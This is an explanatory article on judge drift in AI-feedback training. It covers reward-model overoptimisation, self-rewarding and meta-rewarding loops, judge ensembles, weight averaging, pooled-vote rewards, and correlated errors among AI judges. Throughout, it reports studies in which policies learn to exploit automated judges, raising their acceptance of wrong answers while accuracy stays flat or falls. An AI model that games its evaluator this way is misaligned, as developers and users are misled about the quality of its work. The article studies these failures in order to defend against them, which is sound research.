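# Defences against judge drift in AI-feedback training: ensembles, resets, slower updates and external anchors

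## How an automated judge loses touch with quality during training

AI-feedback training improves a language model, called the policy, using scores from an automated judge instead of from people. Developers turned to automated judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, while a judge can score as many answers as the computing budget allows. The method works as long as the scores track true quality, meaning whatever the judge is supposed to measure, such as the correctness of a solution or the usefulness of a reply. Judge drift occurs when the scores stop tracking quality on the answers the policy currently produces. Scores can then keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, and a developer who watches only the scores will not notice.

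### The training loop

In each round of training, the policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, and the judge scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The next round starts from the adjusted policy. Many designs keep the judge unchanged throughout, while others also update it on data that the policy has helped to produce.

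Two kinds of judge are common. A reward model is a language model with an extra output that returns a single number, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model that receives the question, the answer and scoring instructions, then writes a verdict, often a few lines of reasoning followed by a mark out of five.

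The training algorithms also differ. Reinforcement learning makes answers more probable in proportion to their scores. Preference optimisation uses a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model, although in an AI-feedback loop a judge still has to decide which answer is preferred.

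Most of these methods can include a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, a training term that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the policy before training. For a policy π and a reference π₀, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y generated by the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours answers that are unlikely under the reference.

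### Three failures under one name

People use "drift" for three different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A judge can lose touch with quality without changing, because training moves the policy's answers away from the data on which the judge learned to score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. Suppose longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, so the judge learned to score them higher. Training then pushes the policy towards answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps but still raises the score.

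A different failure occurs when the judge's standard shifts. If developers retrain the judge on the policy's outputs, using labels that the training loop generated, the same answer can earn a three in the first round and a five in the fourth. The standard can also shift while the judge's weights stay fixed. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a small frozen judge scores each answer against criteria that a second model writes for the question, and training updates that second model, so the criteria change.

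The remaining failure occurs when one model both writes the answers and judges them. Each update meant to improve the answers also changes the weights that produce the verdicts, so the policy and the standard shift at the same step. The model may well also accept, when judging, the same errors it makes when writing.

Freezing the judge keeps its standard from changing but does not protect it against unfamiliar answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) kept a judge fixed while a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on school mathematics, and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted still rose from 65% to 89%. When one model serves as both policy and judge, freezing its weights would also stop the policy from learning. A developer can instead copy the model at the start and use the frozen copy as the judge, as *RLSR* (2025) does in most of its experiments. The copy must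 still judge changing answers, and it keeps whatever blind spots the model had when it was copied.

A developer can check whether the judge's standard has moved by running successive versions of the judge over one fixed set of answers. To check whether the answers have become harder to judge, the developer can run one fixed version of the judge over successive policies' answers and compare its verdicts with an answer key. When the same model generates and judges the answers, the developer needs both checks, because either change alone could explain a rising score.

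### What a rising acceptance rate can hide

For a judge that simply accepts or rejects, a line of arithmetic shows how scores and quality come apart. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so:

acceptance rate = accuracy × acceptance of correct answers + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Accuracy here is the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any judge at any point in training, regardless of how either model works.

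The figures in this table are invented, to show the identity at work.

| Invented case | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance rate | Acceptance minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 95% | 60% | 67% | 47 points |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | 20% | 95% | 90% | 91% | 71 points |
| The policy really improves | 89% | 95% | 60% | 91% | 2 points |

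In the middle row, the policy solves as many problems as in the top row, so correct answers still contribute 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 to the acceptance rate. The contribution from wrong answers rises from 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 to 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, which raises acceptance from 67% to 91%. In the bottom row, acceptance reaches the same 91% because the policy solves more problems. A developer cannot distinguish these two cases from the acceptance rate alone and would need to know which answers were correct.

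The last column is the judge–truth gap, the share of outputs the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Discrimination is the judge's acceptance rate on correct answers minus its acceptance rate on wrong ones. In the middle row, discrimination has fallen from 35 points to 5, so the judge's verdict now carries almost no information about correctness, and the model can learn little from further training on it.

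A judge has the most room to err in the policy's favour when tasks are hard or the policy is weak. Acceptance cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. If the policy were right 80% of the time, the same rise in the false-positive rate, from 60% to 90%, would lift acceptance only from 88% to 94%.

### Measuring overoptimisation

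Researchers had often seen a model's score diverge from its quality before anyone measured the effect carefully. Measuring it was expensive because tracking true quality through a training run takes many human ratings. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this expense by replacing the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and tracked the gold score.

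The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small judge's score went on rising. Overoptimisation is the name for training past the turning point, where a higher judge score no longer means higher true quality. The researchers expressed the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning they found that

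true score = d × (α − β log d)

fitted well, with α and β as constants to estimate from the runs. The α term describes the early gains. The β term is the part that eventually wins, and setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, so a smaller β means that training can go further before it does harm. In these runs α hardly depended on the size of the judge, while β shrank steadily as the judge grew. Bigger judges therefore postponed the turn, but none of them abolished it.

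They also studied best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers, the judge selects the one it scores highest and no weights change. The curve in this case was d × (α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose that form using data with n up to 1,000, then checked its predictions at n up to 60,000. Because best-of-n involves no training, the result also shows that selecting on an imperfect score is enough to cause overoptimisation.

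Strengthening the widely used KL penalty made runs stop moving sooner, but at any given distance from the starting point, their gold scores were the same as those of runs without the penalty. In this set-up the penalty worked like early stopping, which helps a developer who knows when to stop but doesn't make the judge harder to exploit. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

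Gao and colleagues also calculated the expected benefit of periodically retraining the judge on fresh human labels. Under their formula, splitting the total distance d into k stages, with a new judge for each, raises the final true score by β × d × log k. This theoretical result assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that distances add up, and it must fail once the stages become too short. Because it concerns labels from outside the training loop, it is a poor argument for retraining a judge on its own verdicts.

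The study covers only one failure, in which a fixed judge scores unfamiliar answers. It uses another model's scores as the ground truth, so it doesn't measure any gap between that gold scorer and what people want. Within those limits, the pattern has held up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score, so the problem remains even without a separate reward model.

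### Models that mark their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), at Meta and New York University, used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They argued that a frozen reward model limits what the policy can learn, and that a judge that improves along with the policy might lift this limit. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to mark an answer. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and marked each one out of five. The researchers averaged three such marks for each answer, then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for DPO unless they tied.

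On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38%, then to 20.44%, and to 22.97% after a fourth round. The gains shrank from 5.44 points to 5.06 and then 2.53, and Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to stop.

The judging seemed to improve as well. In the preprint of *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model's agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rises from 78.7% to 81.7% between the first model and the third. This is only limited evidence against drift, because the rankings came from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written replies, whereas drift concerns the judge's accuracy on what the policy writes now. Over the same rounds, the policy's answers more than doubled in average length, and automated judges are known to favour long answers. A small blind comparison,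 with the researchers themselves as raters, agreed with GPT-4 that the later models were better, so at least part of the gain was real. The preprint leaves open whether reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting flaws in the judge) could occur in such a loop.

The sequel, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024), trained the judge deliberately. It added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own verdicts on the same answer and chooses the better one. The winning and losing verdicts then form a DPO pair for training the model to judge, just as pairs of answers train it to answer. The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for four rounds, but only the first two trained the judge. To limit length, the researchers chose the shortest answer among those near the top score as the preferred one. The length-corrected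 win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for a self-rewarding loop with the same length control but no meta-judge.

Wu and colleagues found that the judge became more lenient as it was trained. They had successive versions of the judge mark answers from the untouched starting model. The average mark rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds of judge training, with many marks at 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions called for whole numbers. Later accounts often cite this study for the claim that the judge's scores bunched together. Sarr (2025), in *What Works in Synthetic Alignment*, an essay on training with AI feedback, describes the scores as "clustering around 5" and suggests that the policy had learned to write uniform answers that satisfied the judge. The original measurement supports the bunching, but the policy's learning cannot explain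 the shift because the answers came from the same unchanged model each time.

The judge probably learned to score generously because it was trained on the meta-judge's choices. The meta-judge preferred the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that scores approached the maximum sooner as a result, and that the judge became less able to tell answers apart.

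The policy still kept improving, according to GPT-4. DPO uses only the order of the answers, which a judge can get right even when its scores are too generous. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on pairs of answers from the starting model rose over the four rounds, from 51% to 57% on pairs that GPT-4 had selected. Its agreement with human rankings also rose, but the rise did not last into the later rounds. Leniency alone therefore does limited damage to a loop that trains on comparisons, at least until so many answers score near the maximum that the scores no longer separate them. It would do more damage if someone used the average score to measure progress or accepted answers above a fixed score.

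### The proposed defences

Sarr's *The Path Forward*, the last essay in the same series (the previous part appeared on 13 November 2025), describes how a judge and a policy that train on each other could magnify a small bias. For example, a judge with a slight bias towards long answers gives them higher rewards, so the policy learns to write longer answers, and retraining the judge on those answers strengthens its bias. The essay then lists five possible stabilisers: different update rates for the judge and policy, penalties for moving away from a fixed starting point, ensembles of different judges, periodic reinitialisation, and validation from outside the loop.

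Sarr first published these as conjectures, without experiments. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) later compared several of them in a toy model. The penalty for moving away from a starting point is similar to the KL penalty. It ties a model to its own earlier state, which may have its own errors, so it slows change without adding evidence about quality.

That leaves four defences, each aimed at a different weakness. An ensemble combines the scores of several judges to keep the policy from gaining much by exploiting any one judge's quirks. A reset returns the judge or the policy to an earlier checkpoint, or retrains it from scratch, to stop small errors from compounding over many rounds. Asymmetric update rates, as proposed here, change the judge more slowly than the policy to keep the standard from following the policy's latest habits. An external anchor adds evidence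 from outside the loop, such as human labels, answer keys or test results, to keep the judge and policy from coming to agree while both move away from true quality.

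## Combining several judges into one score

An ensemble protects against one judge's errors only if the other judges don't share them. If one judge overrates answers that end with a confident summary and the others give no credit for it, the policy gains little by adding a summary. If all the judges overrate these answers equally, the policy gains as much as it would with a single judge.

### Rules for combining scores

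For k judges with scores r₁ to rₖ, the simplest rule is the mean, (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k. If the judges' errors are independent and equally large, averaging divides the variance of the error by k. One judge's overrating still raises the mean, though only by a kth of its size. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also tested two more cautious rules:

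minimum (worst case): reward = min(r₁, …, rₖ)

penalised mean: reward = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement lowers the combined score. If the combined score is instead the lowest score any judge gives, an answer that exploits some judges gains nothing extra as long as one judge scores it correctly.

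The following scores, out of ten, are invented. The exploited answer triggers a quirk of judge A, and λ is ½.

| Invented answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited answer | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7.0 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Good answer | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Good answer that judge C misreads | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

Judge A alone would score the exploited answer four points above the ordinary good one. Averaging the judges' scores cuts that lead to 0.3 points, and both cautious rules put the ordinary good answer ahead.

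The bottom row shows how the cautious rules can penalise a good answer. Judge C gives it a low score, perhaps because its method is unusual, and both rules then rank it below the exploited answer. When judges disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show whether that judge scored too high or too low. The minimum also becomes stricter as the ensemble grows, because each added judge might give a low score.

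All these rules need scores on a common scale, which reward models do not automatically provide. Training on pairs of answers fixes only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so one judge can score everything ten points higher than another and still rank answers identically. Taking the minimum would then always select the lower-scoring judge's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

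A fourth rule merges the judges into one model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the weights of M reward models, φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M, and used the result as the judge. When the models differ only slightly, the merged model's score is close to the mean of their separate scores.

Averaging the judges' weights differs from averaging their scores in how it treats features that only some judges have learned. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues showed that the effect of a feature learned by a fraction p of the judges is scaled by p when the scores are averaged, but by p² when the weights are averaged. Suppose judge A's quirk accounts for five of the ten points it gave the exploited answer. With three judges, averaging the scores keeps about 1.7 of those points and averaging the weights keeps about 0.6, which would lower the exploited answer's score from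 7.0 to about 5.9, below that of the ordinary good answer. Averaging the weights would also reduce the effect of a sound criterion that only one judge had learned by the same factor.

### Sources of diversity and their costs

The easiest way to make judges differ is to change the random seed. Each judge starts from the same pretrained language model, and the seed sets the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Ramé and colleagues added variety by changing the learning rate and other settings, and by starting the judges from different checkpoints of an earlier training stage. They also tried averaging checkpoints from a single judge's training run, which worked less well. Early checkpoints were less accurate, and late ones were too similar to add much.

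Developers can also give each judge different training data, but each judge then has fewer examples unless the developer pays for more labels. Coste and colleagues trained every judge on the full set because smaller sets produce weaker judges. A separate pretraining run for each judge changes more of what it has learned, but costs far more. Ready-made models from different families avoid that expense, although they may differ in quality as well as in their errors.

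The mean, the minimum and the penalised mean all require every judge to score every answer, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of judges. Merging the judges by averaging their weights still requires several training runs, but scoring then takes only the memory and computation of one model. However, weight averaging works only when the judges share their pretraining, which excludes judges from different model families, because independently trained networks do not arrange what they learn in matching weights.

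Some ensembles are a compromise between one judge and several complete ones. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merged reward models, describes ensembles that share one model body and have several output layers, and others that add several sets of LoRA weights (small trainable additions to a larger model). In the comparison it cites, the LoRA version resisted reward hacking better.

### Experiments with ensembles of reward models

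Coste and colleagues adapted the gold-scorer experiment of Gao and colleagues to open models. Their gold scorer, which had 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They usually trained five judges at a time, with different seeds. The judges in the main comparison had 44 million parameters each, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

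In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores exceeded the average for a single judge by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single judge, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy lost much of its improvement as a result.

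With noisy labels, the variance between the judges' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. This is consistent with the policy finding answers that individual judges overrated. The judges stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment did not test whether an ensemble would help when a loop retrains its judges on the policy's output.

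Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human preference data and varied the pretraining, and they reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times, giving 25 judges at each size. They could then compare ensembles of five judges from separate pretraining runs with ensembles of five judges that differed only in fine-tuning.

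The judges' accuracies on familiar data varied by only about a percentage point, but their choices differed much more when they had to pick the best of 16 newly generated summaries. Two 3-billion-parameter judges from different pretraining runs chose the same summary 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two from the same run. A test on held-out preference data would not have revealed this difference.

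The extra diversity helped. When the largest judges chose among 64 summaries of Reddit posts, their choice beat the untrained policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single judge, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble. Both ensembles used the mean score. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the judges' errors. PaLM 2, prompted to act as an evaluator, also favoured the ensembles over single judges, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation during reinforcement learning than the reward model's did.

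The gap between the two kinds of ensemble was widest when optimisation was strong and the judges were small. On a dialogue task with 220-million-parameter judges, the researchers halved the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025. The evaluator's average score then changed as follows:

| Judge used in training | Score at 0.05 | Score at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
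| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Performance declined even with the pretraining ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that every judge in an ensemble rewarded. For instance, after training for helpfulness with 770-million-parameter judges, about half the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data.

The choice of rule mattered less here than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and the minimum was generally worse, although cautious rules had a slight advantage with small judges on the summary task. Noise may explain part of the difference, since a cautious rule has more errors to correct when individual judges are unreliable. When judges are reasonably accurate, replacing one with a judge that differs more from the others looks more useful than refining the rule.

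*WARM* tested merging judges' weights into a single model, which takes less computing than running each judge separately. Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small reward models to compare summaries, using preference labels from a larger language model, PaLM-L. On unfamiliar summaries, merging two judges' weights gave about the same accuracy as averaging their scores. The merged judge did slightly better when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, apparently because it memorised fewer of the wrong labels.

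In reinforcement learning, merging judges by averaging their weights raised the policy's score from a separate, larger reward model and delayed the score's decline. PaLM-L preferred a policy trained on a merged judge to one trained on a single judge in 79.4% of comparisons. PaLM-L had also labelled the judges' training data, so this result measures how well the policy satisfied the source of the labels, not whether people would agree. Merging ten judges delayed the decline further than merging six but did not raise the peak. The researchers tested score averaging with only two judges because of the computation it requires, so the results don't show that weight averaging beats a full-sized ensemble.

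### Pooling the answers of several policies

These experiments used separate reward models, whereas a self-rewarding policy supplies its own scores. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied policies that answer a question several times and treat their most common answer as correct. This vote replaces a judge model's written verdict, and it rewards a mistake most reliably when the policy makes that mistake consistently.

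To describe what goes wrong, the researchers compared each reward r with the reward r* that an answer key would give, and defined three biases:

- Reward noise is the average of |r − r*| over the policy's answers.
- Self-feedback bias is 1 minus the average of |r − r̃|, where r̃ is the reward the answer would receive from its own policy's vote alone. A value of 1 means that the reward simply repeats that vote.
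- Symmetry bias compares under-reward with over-reward. It is the total under-reward divided by the total over-reward, minus p/(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. It equals zero if errors strike right and wrong answers equally often, and it is negative when over-reward dominates.

When the reward is simply accept or reject, the judge–truth gap equals over-reward (accepting wrong answers) minus under-reward (rejecting right ones), each averaged over all answers. Separating the two shows which does more harm. In a test on arithmetic problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, over-reward did more. The researchers used an answer key to correct some of the vote's mistakes during training. Final accuracy was 57.6% with no corrections, 83.1% with half the over-rewards removed, and 74.8% with every under-reward removed.

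One remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), trains several policies together and pools their answers. For each possible answer to a question, it calculates the share of each policy's responses that give that answer, then averages those shares across policies. In an invented example, the correct answer is 41 and two policies each answer eight times. The first answers 42 six times and 41 twice. The second answers 41 six times, 42 once and 40 once. A vote within the first policy would reward its six wrong answers and neither of its correct ones. In the pool, the correct answer wins with eight votes out of 16, against seven for 42.

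The reward does not follow the winner completely. For each answer, RLER computes

reward = (1 − α) × pooled share + α × (1 if the answer leads the pool, otherwise 0)

Here α measures confidence in the leading answer and equals that answer's pooled share, adjusted for the probabilities the policies assigned to the words of their solutions. With α = 0.5, the correct answer in the example earns 0.75 and the answer 42 earns about 0.22. The value of α also limits how many copies of the leading answer enter the update, so that answer has less influence on training when confidence in it is low.

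All the policies start from the same model. To make them diverge, the researchers update each one on a different portion of the questions, although the answers in each update come from the whole pool. At the end they merge the policies' weights, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than one policy.

The main experiment trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. A smaller experiment trained four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic.

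| Source of reward | Six mathematics benchmarks | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 41.5% |
| One policy's written verdicts | 13.4% | 48.3% |
| One policy's majority vote | 33.0% | 57.4% |
| Best earlier self-reward method | 35.3% | 60.4% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 71.5% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 93.2% |

RLER beat a single policy's vote by 4.5 points on the six benchmarks, and the strongest earlier method by 2.2 points. (The paper's headline figures, 6.2% above the best earlier method and 3.6% below the answer key, are relative differences.) On arithmetic it beat the single vote by 14.1 points but remained more than 20 points short of the answer key. Pooling the votes accounted for 10.2 of those 14.1 points, and the adjustable reward and the selection of answers added the rest. A single policy that wrote verdicts on its own work was less accurate on the six benchmarks after training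 than before.

The measured biases also fell. The reward still closely matched the policy's own vote when the pooled majority was right, but the match weakened when the majority was wrong. Selection reduced reward noise on those wrong-majority questions from 65.5% to 50.5%, so much of the reward was still misdirected.

Both methods generated 16 answers per question in the main experiment, so RLER's advantage did not come from more sampling. However, RLER needed about twice the memory. With the same total number of answers, four policies performed barely better than two, and eight performed slightly worse because each contributed only two answers per question.

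The benefit of pooling also shrank during training. The pooled majority was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the average policy two-fifths of the way through, but only 2.1 points more accurate by the end. The policies' answers remained about as varied as before, so variety alone did not maintain the size of the advantage. RLER also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but much harder for essays or advice.

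### Larger searches and longer training

An ensemble has to withstand a policy, or a search, that looks for high scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how the risk grows when the judges' mean score selects the best of K answers. If errors are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, the expected amount by which the winning score overstates quality is at most

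√(2v log K)

apart from any error that affects every answer to the prompt equally. Here v bounds the variance of the ensemble's error. Five judges with independent, equally large errors reduce v to a fifth of its value for one judge. They can therefore search K⁵ answers before the bound reaches the level that one judge has at K, or 100,000 answers instead of 10. Correlated errors make the real advantage smaller, and the calculation does not cover a policy that keeps adapting to its judges.

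Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Together, the judges chose a correct answer slightly more often than single judges did on average, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Combining the judges reduced score inflation more clearly than it improved the choice of answers. No other rule for combining the scores, including taking the minimum or penalising disagreement, chose correct answers reliably more often than the plain mean. However, the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test had little power to detect differences between the rules.

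Longer training gives a policy more chance to find flaws that the judges share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the average verdict of four evaluators: itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy on GSM8K rose at first. As training continued, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Averaging reduced the noise and the influence of any one model's quirks, but this protection lasted only while optimisation was limited.

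## Why different judges accept the same wrong answers

The ensemble in the last experiment failed even though its evaluators came from four model families. The families may already have shared errors, or training may have led the policy to wrong answers that all of them accepted. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found evidence of both by training policies on a judge's verdicts and checking their answers against an answer key that no judge saw.

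### Training with a hidden answer key

Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3-4B and the GSM8K problems. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The judge was the same model with its weights fixed. It was given the question and the answer but no reference solution, and it scored each answer between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones for the same question and trained the policy on the pairs with DPO. A program then checked the policy's final answers on 1,319 separate test questions against the answer key.

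Across three random seeds, the judge's average acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%, so the gap between them grew from 52 points to 74. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, accuracy rose by 3 points, so the training method alone does not explain the widening gap. Zhou repeated the experiment with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, scaling the policy and judge together, and the final gap on a 128-question subset was between 53 and 64 points at every size.

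The study is a single-author preprint. Its main set-up kept accuracy low by switching off the model's thinking mode and having the policy return a final answer with a short structured trace. When allowed to reason, the same model solved 93% of the problems, so the gap could not exceed 7 points. The large gaps therefore arise on tasks that the policy mostly gets wrong.

The results also depended on the random seed. Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge in five runs that differed only in their seed. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of them, again with no significant change in accuracy, and fell slightly in the other two.

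Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern when policies wrote ordinary worked solutions. Wang used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against separate frozen judges, in 12 policy-judge pairings. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where it was recorded, but average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose more than 4 points above its starting value. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

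A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong solution to a problem about three children's drawings. The policy correctly worked out that the children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these to get 31 instead of 41. Nothing in the solution looks like a trick aimed at the judge.

Wang also trained both policies with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points of accuracy (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's verdicts seem to have limited its accuracy. The smaller one gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero. Its flat accuracy under the judges may be due as much to the short training run as to the reward.

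### How much the judges' errors overlap

Zhou next asked two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, to judge the Qwen policy's answers. Before training, the Qwen judge accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, Llama 48.0% and Gemma 76.4%. All three accepted the same wrong answer 43.8% of the time, compared with the 24% (0.651 × 0.480 × 0.764) expected if their errors were independent.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Before training | After training on the Qwen judge |
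|---|---|---|
| Llama alone, the strictest of the three | 48% | 57% |
| All three, if errors were independent | 24% | 47% |
| All three, as measured | 44% | 55% |

Requiring unanimity removed only a few of the wrong answers that Llama would have accepted alone. The figures after training come from the seed most favourable to the ensemble. The judges unanimously accepted 65% of wrong answers when averaged over three seeds.

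After training, Gemma accepted 92% of wrong answers, so it could rarely disagree with another judge that accepted one. This brings the measured and independent figures closer together, but does not show that the judges had become more independent. Training also created new shared errors. All three judges accepted wrong answers to 255 questions where they had not all done so before, and for 117 of those questions, none of them had accepted the policy's answer before training.

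On programming problems, with no training against a judge, the judges' errors overlapped proportionally more, but the ensemble was more useful. All three judges accepted the same 16% of wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The strictest judge alone accepted 26%.

Studies of larger panels suggest that the overlap is not peculiar to small models or to Zhou's tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, converted the average correlation ρ between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

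effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main panel of ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, compared pairs of answers from a public benchmark. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel's average vote was about as noisy as the average of 3.5 independent judges. Afrin and Shihab's bound on how much a search for high-scoring answers can inflate scores depends on the same variance. If scores were as correlated as votes, a search using these ten judges could cover roughly 3,000 answers with the same bound on inflation as a search of 10 answers using one judge. With ten independent judges, it could cover ten billion.

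More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and by the formula they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, about 0.07, between frontier and weaker open-weight models. Adding five weaker judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-model frontier panel was still more accurate on that benchmark, at 93.3%, so adding less accurate judges for their independence is not always worthwhile.

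*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result for nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would be about 94% accurate. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even when they used the correct answers.

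A third of Kohli's items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Neither study trained a policy against its panel, so their correlations apply to ordinary answers. A policy that learns what its judges score highly can produce worse answers than these.

### Why changing the voting rule does not solve the problem

Zhou gives a proof that a large class of voting rules cannot correct for judges responding to the same signal. Let s measure how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i accepts it. The proof assumes that qᵢ(s) never falls as s rises, and that the judges decide independently given s. It covers every monotone rule, including the mean, the minimum and the majority vote. A rule is monotone if changing a rejection to an acceptance never lowers the combined score.

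To see why, give each judge a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose that the judge accepts when this number is no greater than qᵢ(s). Now make the answer more plausible while keeping the random numbers the same. Some rejections may become acceptances, but no acceptance can become a rejection, so the combined score cannot fall. A unanimous acceptance earns the full reward of 1, which means the expected reward is at least

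q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₖ(s)

If a wrong answer is plausible enough that every judge's probability of accepting it is close to 1, the product of those probabilities is also close to 1, and so is the reward.

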